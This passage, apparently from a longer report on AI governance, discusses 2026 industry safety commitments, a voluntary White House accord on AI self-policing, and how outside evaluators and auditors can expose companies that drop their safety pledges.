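On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's speed, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

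The difference between the steps tracks how much each one burdens a company. Evaluators take up staff time and may find embarrassing faults, but they need not delay a model. A company that slows down alone could fall behind its rivals. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to slow down only with the rest of the industry, and the company's delay in November was a limited exception to that plan.

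On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so the penalty for ignoring it would be a loss of goodwill and perhaps of favour with the government. That loss could be large for a company that wants public contracts, depending on how much the administration cares about the accord. The Defense Department had already shown with Anthropic that it could punish a company for being too strict.

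A joint promise puts a company at less of a disadvantage than a separate one. If every company pays for an auditor, the running cost relative to a rival is close to zero. The accord has this effect only for the measures it covers, and it doesn't set a common speed of development or a minimum budget for safety.

Auditors and evaluators can also make it harder for a company to hide that it has dropped a commitment. If someone outside OpenAI had checked the Superalignment team's computing power every month, the shortfall could have become public long before the team dissolved. The review by METR and Redwood Research found faults that OpenAI's customers and rivals could not have seen. But a company can give evaluators access without promising to act on what they find, and it could withdraw that access unless a law or contract prevented it.
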